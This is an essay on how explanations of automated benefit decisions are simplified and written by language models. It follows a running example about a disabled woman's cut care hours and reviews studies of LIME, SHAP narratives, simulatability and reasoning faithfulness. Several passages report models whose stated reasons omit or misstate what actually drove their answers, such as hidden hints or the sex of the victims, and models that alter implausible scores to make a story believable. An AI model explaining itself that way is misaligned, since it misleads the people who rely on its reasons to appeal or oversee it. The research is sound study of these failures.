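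Only one study here specifically involved disabled people, and it concerned sight loss. Peixoto and colleagues built a program that predicts traffic and offers simplified and detailed versions of LIME and SHAP explanations. They adapted it for screen readers and added text descriptions on the advice of accessibility experts. Ten people signed up for an online session in November 2024, but only three took an active part, two of them blind and one with low vision. All three said the detailed explanations contained more information but the simplified ones gave them a better overall understanding. They also found tables hard to picture when a screen reader read them aloud.

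This is the opinion of three people, and nobody tested what they had understood. The simplified text description also left out the recorded speed and the share of the road that vehicles occupied, both of which the description of the detailed LIME chart gave. It explained how to compare the bars, but someone who relied on it could not notice a faulty sensor. The participants wanted an overview first and the detailed LIME explanation when they needed to understand more, which seems sensible for a traffic manager who can ask for both.

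The participants may have had difficulty with tables partly because a listener has to remember the column headings. People with intellectual disabilities could also struggle to remember them, though for a different reason. But the participants were adults with general knowledge of AI, and the text descriptions written for them would be far too hard for most easy-read users. One description, for example, includes the statement that features may have positive or negative SHAP values.

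### When a simplification deceives

More experiments would show how much detail readers can manage, but not what an agency may leave out. Philosophers have approached that question by comparing explanations of AI with idealisations in science, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory easier to use. For instance, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles have no size and do not attract each other. These assumptions are false, but the law predicts the behaviour of ordinary gases well.

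A letter based on the shorter explanation from the LIME example could read: "Everyone gets 6 hours. You get 3 more hours for each task you need help with. You need help with 3 tasks. That makes 15 hours." Every sentence is true and the sum is correct, but the letter describes the formula as if living alone made no difference, and it omits the one fact that Joan could have challenged.

The simplest criterion is truth. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that nobody should use black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them "must be wrong". Joan's letter passes if this only means that an explanation must contain no false statements, but fails if it means that the agency should use a model simple enough to show in full, because the agency has such a model and is hiding part of it. The stricter version would protect Joan,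 but it wouldn't help someone whose lender has already used a complicated model.

Critics also object that a separate, simpler model only rationalises what the real one did, since it reaches its results in another way. Defenders answer that people learn a lot from scientific models that are neither perfectly accurate nor built like the things they represent. On this view, an explanation is legitimate if it gives people a genuine understanding of the system. Joan's letter would do well by this standard. She would learn that needing more help brings more hours, and could correctly predict that a fourth task would give her 18 hours. She might get full marks on the kind of test Chromik and colleagues used without ever finding out about the entry she needs.

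Sullivan accepts that falsehood alone isn't the problem and asks what distinguishes a good distortion from a bad one. Her example of a bad one is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model tracked nitrogen from roads for only 5 kilometres but nitrogen from farms much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and its makers later removed the simplification. Sullivan proposes evaluating explanation methods for similar failures, and finds them in leading feature attribution methods and in counterfactuals.

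Joan's letter resembles the nitrogen model. The entry about her sister caused most of the loss in hours, but a reader who compared the letter with last year's 23 hours would blame the tasks for all of it, because the letter mentions nothing else that could have changed. This is a bad distortion if the letter is meant to help people appeal, but the agency could reply that it is only meant to give a general idea of how budgets work. A criterion that depends on purpose therefore protects Joan only if someone other than the agency decides the purpose.

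It might also matter whether readers know that an explanation is simplified. An engineer using the ideal gas law knows it fails at very high pressures and can switch to a better equation. The agency could add, "We also looked at other things. You can ask us about them." That would be honest, and a good helper would ask. But Joan would have to guess that one of the "other things" was wrong, and the sum in her letter already seems to account for all her hours.

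The agency also cannot defend the letter by saying that it did not mean to deceive anyone. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that deceptive explanations can result from technical limits, readers' biases and an organisation's priorities as well as from malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues show in a user study that an explanation can deceive people even when it follows the recommended practices for explaining AI. Joan's letter has the virtues of being short, concrete and free of jargon, but these would also make her more likely to believe that it was complete.

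The credit examples suggest choosing facts that would help the reader appeal. A fact should stay in if correcting it would change the result and the reader could recognise a mistake in it. For a lender with dozens of facts, this rule could still leave too many for one letter. For Joan, the agency could make room by dropping two figures she has no way to dispute, the 6 hours that everyone gets and the 3 hours per task: "You get 15 hours. We think you need help with 3 tasks. We think you live with your sister. People who live alone get 5 more hours." This letter is one word longer than the other one.

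## Explanations written by language models

An agency with thousands of clients would need thousands of letters like Joan's every year, and a language model can write them for almost no money. In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), having a language model write and grade each explanation cost about 0.4 US cents.

The dangers depend on where the language model gets the reasons. It may receive scores that a method such as SHAP calculated for another system, for instance a lender's risk model, and turn them into prose. Anyone who has the scores can check the prose against them. A language model may also make the decision itself and explain its own reasons. There are no scores to compare those reasons with, so researchers test them by observing how the model behaves. Most of the readers in this research were other language models, and none of the studies set out to test people with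 cognitive disabilities.

### From scores to prose

Zytek and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built Explingo to turn SHAP scores into short texts, which researchers call narratives. It has two parts, Narrator and Grader, and both use OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The system works like this:

1. A program keeps the few inputs with the largest SHAP scores.
2. It lists each input's name, recorded value and score. It adds a sentence about what the model predicts and, usually, some sample narratives in the style the user wants.
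3. Narrator turns the list into a narrative.
4. Grader compares the narrative with the list and gives it marks.
5. If the marks are too low, the system can discard the narrative and show the user a chart of the scores.

In one example, the list for a house-price prediction shows a living area of 2,090 square feet with a score of +16,382.07, and Narrator writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. For Joan, an entry such as "household: with relative, −5" could become "We think you live with a relative. This took away 5 hours." The list includes the recorded fact as well as its effect, so the reader can notice a mistake they would miss if given only a reason like "length of residence."

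Grader uses four measures:

| Measure | What earns a high mark | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything in the narrative matches the list | 0 or 1 |
| Completeness | The narrative gives every listed input, its value and whether it raised or lowered the prediction | 0 to 2 |
| Fluency | The style resembles the samples | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | The narrative uses few words per input | 0 to 4 |

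Completeness covers only the inputs on the list. If the program dropped the entry about Joan's sister in step 1, a narrative without it could still get full marks.

Zytek and colleagues adjusted Grader's instructions for judging accuracy until its marks matched people's on 96% of 50 narratives. Its marks may match less often on new narratives, because they used those same 50 to adjust it. It passed one of the 16 narratives that contained mistakes. An early version regularly missed errors in the direction of an effect if the numbers were right, so it might have accepted "Living with a relative gave you 5 more hours" when the true effect was 5 fewer.

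Sample narratives improved the style but reduced accuracy. The table gives the average marks after Zytek and colleagues converted every measure to a scale of 0 to 4:

| Handwritten samples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |

With five samples, Grader accepted about 78% of the narratives as accurate. Some of the rejections were probably mistakes. For example, Grader had no information about normal file sizes, so it may have marked "the larger file size" as wrong.

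MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* also reports that errors became more likely as the researchers added guidelines to control the style. Easy read consists largely of style guidelines, so it may make errors more likely too, although Zytek and colleagues did not test Explingo with those guidelines. The chart in step 5 would not help most easy-read users, so if Joan's narrative failed the check, a person would have to write her letter.

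### Signs, ranks and values

Checking the details of a narrative separately shows what kind of mistake it contains, which a single accuracy score doesn't. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) check three details for each factor: its sign (whether it raised or lowered the result), its rank by importance, and its recorded value. A second language model reads the narrative and enters these details in a form, and an ordinary program then compares the form with the SHAP scores.

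The check worked well in a small trial. It flagged all 60 narratives that the researchers had generated from scrambled scores. It also flagged eight of 60 that team members had written by hand, and seven of those were wrong or ambiguous.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then tested four language models on predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' exams. Each narrative covered the four most important factors. Detailed instructions helped a great deal:

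| Correct in the narrative | Detailed instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 96–99% | 94–97% |
| Signs | 96–99% | 77–92% |
| Ranks | 82–93% | 64–80% |

Swapping two factors counts as two rank errors, which makes that row look worse. A wrong sign matters more to someone who wants to appeal, because it could lead them to dispute an entry that helped them.

Newer models can correct many of these mistakes if a program points them out. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) deliberately started with the worst of four batches of narratives. Of its 100 narratives, 31 had at least one error of sign, rank or value. After checks and revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced that number to three. If that rate held for Idaho's 3,600 participants, about 108 people a year would receive a letter with an error. When He and Martens added a language model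 that suggested ways to make the text flow better, ranks became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

Simplifying an explanation's layout can misstate the direction of a factor's effect. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system that writes separate narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same SHAP scores. In one draft for a patient, the system listed all the main factors under a heading that presented them as reasons for predicting a stroke, although two of them, hypertension and gender, had pushed the prediction the other way. The single heading was a natural choice for a simple text because one list is easier to follow than two. A reviewing model caught the mistake and sent the draft back.

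Language models also change scores that look implausible. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the factors and the sign of every score, then requested narratives as before. An altered table might imply that scoring goals hurt a football team's chance of an award. The models restored 15% to 31% of the original signs, compared with about 4% expected from their usual error rate. The researchers suspect that the models were making the story more believable.

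In that experiment the believable sign was also the true one, but a real scoring system may use a strange factor, such as "age of automobile" in a credit decision. If a language model replaced a strange reason with a sensible one, the credit notice would be more plausible but less faithful, and the change might hide a fault in the lender's system.

In these experiments, the language model was also told to suggest briefly why each factor might have had its effect. These suggestions come from the model's general knowledge, so nobody can check them against the scores. In Joan's letter, "You get fewer hours because your sister can help you" would add a reason that isn't in the formula. It would also encourage Joan's mistaken idea that her sister must now do the support worker's job.

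A narrative that matches every score can still be unfaithful, because the scores may misrepresent the system. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, like He and Martens, state that their checks assume the SHAP scores are right. If Joan's agency used the model that combines living alone and cooking, a letter reporting SHAP's −4 for each would pass the checks of sign, rank and value but mislead her about what a correction would restore.

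### More confidence but no better decisions

A faithful and well-written explanation may still not help anyone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, measured utility in five experiments on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They generated the narrative explanations with a method that had scored over 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study.

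No people took part as judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the narratives, also played the part of the readers and made 2,730 judgements. In the comparisons below, they had the SHAP scores whether or not they saw a narrative:

| Judges' task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
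| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a forecast's error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast was based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The estimates were imprecise, however, so the narratives could have helped somewhat.

The placebo was a narrative about a different week. Judges who received it were right 45.8% of the time, almost the same as with no narrative. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase was significant for the correct narrative and just short of significant for the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that receiving a text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. The results are consistent with this conclusion,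 but the increase was only about a tenth of a point.

The experiment with corrupted data is more relevant to appeals. Lukassen and colleagues altered the household's past consumption figures to be too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The forecasting model used the false figures, and the narratives described its calculations as if nothing were wrong. Judges who saw a narrative were half as likely to notice that the forecast was unreliable. Joan's budget also came from a correct calculation on a false record, and a fluent letter might make a support worker less suspicious.

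Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse for people than for the judges, because fluent writing may sway people more easily, but nobody has tested this with their narratives. The problem could also be milder for people. The judges could read the SHAP scores, so the prose mostly repeated what they already had, but it may be the only explanation available to someone who can't use a table of scores.

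### The shortest faithful description of a formula

If longer explanations are harder to read, an agency needs to know how short one can be before it stops being faithful. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, proposed a way to measure this. They begin with a formula that a program has fitted to some data. One language model, the explainer, describes the formula in words. Another, the validator, tries to reconstruct the formula from the description. A program then runs the original and the reconstruction on the same 200 sets of inputs and finds the largest difference between their results:

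δ = max |f̂(x) − f*(x)|

Here f* is the original formula, f̂ is the reconstruction and x is a set of inputs. The description passes if δ is no more than 2% of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results normally vary. If it fails, the explainer writes a more detailed one. There are five levels:

1. the overall trend
2. each term in the formula and the direction of its effect
3. the relative size of the effects
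4. curves and combined effects
5. a full mathematical account of every term

The lowest level that passes shows how much detail the formula needs.

This test would reject "6 hours, plus 3 per task", the short letter that LIME's trade-off favoured for Joan's agency. LIME adds up the errors, whereas Mayrhuber and colleagues use the largest one. The reconstructed formula would be 5 hours too low for anyone living alone, so the letter would fail however few such people there were.

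In 84% of 250 runs, the explainer eventually produced a description that passed. It had done so by the second level in 57% of runs and by the third in 70%. It always succeeded with a formula that only multiplied two inputs, and it succeeded 62% of the time with the most difficult set. Some formulas fitted their data badly, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, but most of their descriptions passed too. The test measures only whether a description matches the formula, so an accurate description of Idaho's poor formula would also have passed.

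The formulas were small, with 3 to 17 nodes. A node is a number, an input or an operation such as addition. Joan's formula has nine, but Idaho's, with dollar amounts for many different answers, would have far more than 17. Mayrhuber and colleagues used one small language model, Llama 3 8B, as both explainer and validator. Much of the variation in their results came from the model rather than the formulas.

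No people read the descriptions, and less detailed descriptions aren't necessarily easy to read. Descriptions at the second level were supposed to give only the terms and their directions. Nobody could reconstruct exact numbers from those, so the descriptions that passed presumably included the numbers anyway. The test also covers the whole formula rather than an individual decision. "Everyone gets 6 hours, plus 3 for each task, plus 5 if they live alone" would pass, but Joan would still need to see what the assessor had recorded about her.

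### Whether a model's own reasons predict its behaviour

An agency could also give Joan's whole file to a language model and have it set her hours and write an explanation. There would then be no formula to reconstruct, so researchers instead use a simulatability test, which measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers in related cases. If the explanation is that Joan got fewer hours because she lives with a relative, an observer should be able to predict that the model would give more hours to a similar person who lives alone.

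In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Five other language models, acting as observers, predicted their answers to 7,000 related cases. In most of the datasets, the related case came from real data and differed from the original in one or two facts. Each observer made a prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated:

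Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, their error rate falls by a third, from 30% to 20%, so the gain is 33%. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observers.

The explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. In percentage points, the observers became 4 to 11 points more accurate. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on questions about diabetes.

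Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family of models was 28% to 33% with these replacements, compared with 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that a model has some self-knowledge that other models lack. But the difference was only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have given without information about how the first reached its answer.

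Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The sex of the victims had apparently made the difference, but anyone challenging the first answer on the basis of its explanation would have argued about action and inaction.

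Such failures did not always involve sensitive characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were linked to changes in education and occupation, but not to changes in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words.

The result of a simulatability test also depends on which related cases the researchers choose. Consider two letters to Joan. One gives 6 hours for everyone and 3 for each task, and leaves out living alone. The other gives her recorded entries and the 5 extra hours for living alone, but not the hours per task. An observer tries to predict three changes to her record:

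| Change to Joan's record | Correct hours | Prediction from the letter about tasks | Prediction from the letter about living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs help with a fourth task | 18 | 18 | Unknown |
| She lives alone | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Both | 23 | 18 | Unknown |

The letters tie because each allows one correct prediction out of three. But the second row describes Joan's actual circumstances, and she can learn what she would gain by correcting the record only from the letter about living alone. A test of explanations meant for appeals should give extra weight to changes that would correct a likely mistake.

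### Causes missing from the stated reasons

An explanation can make a model more predictable on average and still omit what decided a particular case. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) looked for such omissions by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints suggested that the user preferred a certain answer, and others were hidden in the question's formatting or technical data. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

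Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, and Young had already found that different ways of classifying the same cases could change the result by almost 13 percentage points, but the gap here is about 59 points. This gap matters for letters because an agency would probably base them on the answer and never show the person the reasoning.

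Suppose an official had written in Joan's file, "I think she exaggerates." A language model might reduce her hours because of this remark, then give her cooking and her household as the reasons, both of which would sound sensible. Joan could correct the entry about her sister and still not get her hours back, because she would not know about the remark.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a shortcut. Information from the file should reach the answer through the written reasoning, but some may reach it directly. The reasoning is faithful only if it contains enough to produce the answer, includes everything in the file that affected the answer, and is what the model actually uses. The explanation that omits the official's remark fails the second requirement. It might also fail the third, if the number was already fixed before the model wrote any reasons.

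*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A model that had to add up Joan's hours step by step might therefore explain them more faithfully than one that formed a general impression of her file.

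Mayne and colleagues object that tests with planted hints become less informative as models improve, because the hints stop influencing the models. This is a fair criticism of the method, but a real person's file contains many remarks that might influence a model and that nobody planted or listed. Joan cannot tell from an average gain in simulatability whether one of those remarks decided her case.

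Zytek told MIT News that using the language model only for wording gives it fewer opportunities to introduce errors. Joan's agency would do this by letting the formula set the hours and giving the language model the result, the entries and their effects. Someone could then check every sentence of the letter against that information.

### Rewriting an explanation at a lower reading level

No study appears to have measured whether rewriting an explanation of an AI decision at a lower reading level makes it less faithful to the system. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) came fairly close in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*. They asked four language models to answer questions about hate speech, health claims and logic, and to explain each answer in three sentences. The instructions specified a reader in sixth grade (about 11 years old), middle school, high school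 or college.

The requested level changed the difficulty of the text less than the researchers intended and had little effect on how often the models answered correctly. Another language model checked the explanations for errors and generally rated the simpler ones lower, although their errors tended to be minor. Five people with university degrees rated a sample. They were fairly satisfied with all four levels but identified the intended level only 24% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

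Hsu and colleagues measured the quality of the text, not whether it gave the actual reasons for the model's decisions. Their language models also wrote a new explanation for each level instead of simplifying an existing one. Musicco and colleagues measured how well narratives for different audiences match the same SHAP scores. But a patient and a data scientist want different information as well as different language. A narrative that matches the scores may also still misrepresent how the model made its decision.

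Researchers could combine the existing methods to fill this gap. They could start with a simple formula like Joan's, write a technical explanation of it, and have someone turn that into easy read. Observers would then use each version to predict the results for related cases. If language models made worse predictions with the easy version, the rewriting probably removed or changed something important. If they did equally well with both but people with intellectual disabilities struggled with the easy version, the text kept the information but was still too hard. Because the formula gives researchers every correct answer in advance, they could ask Joan, "How many hours would you get if you lived alone?" and compare her answer with the correct one, 20.
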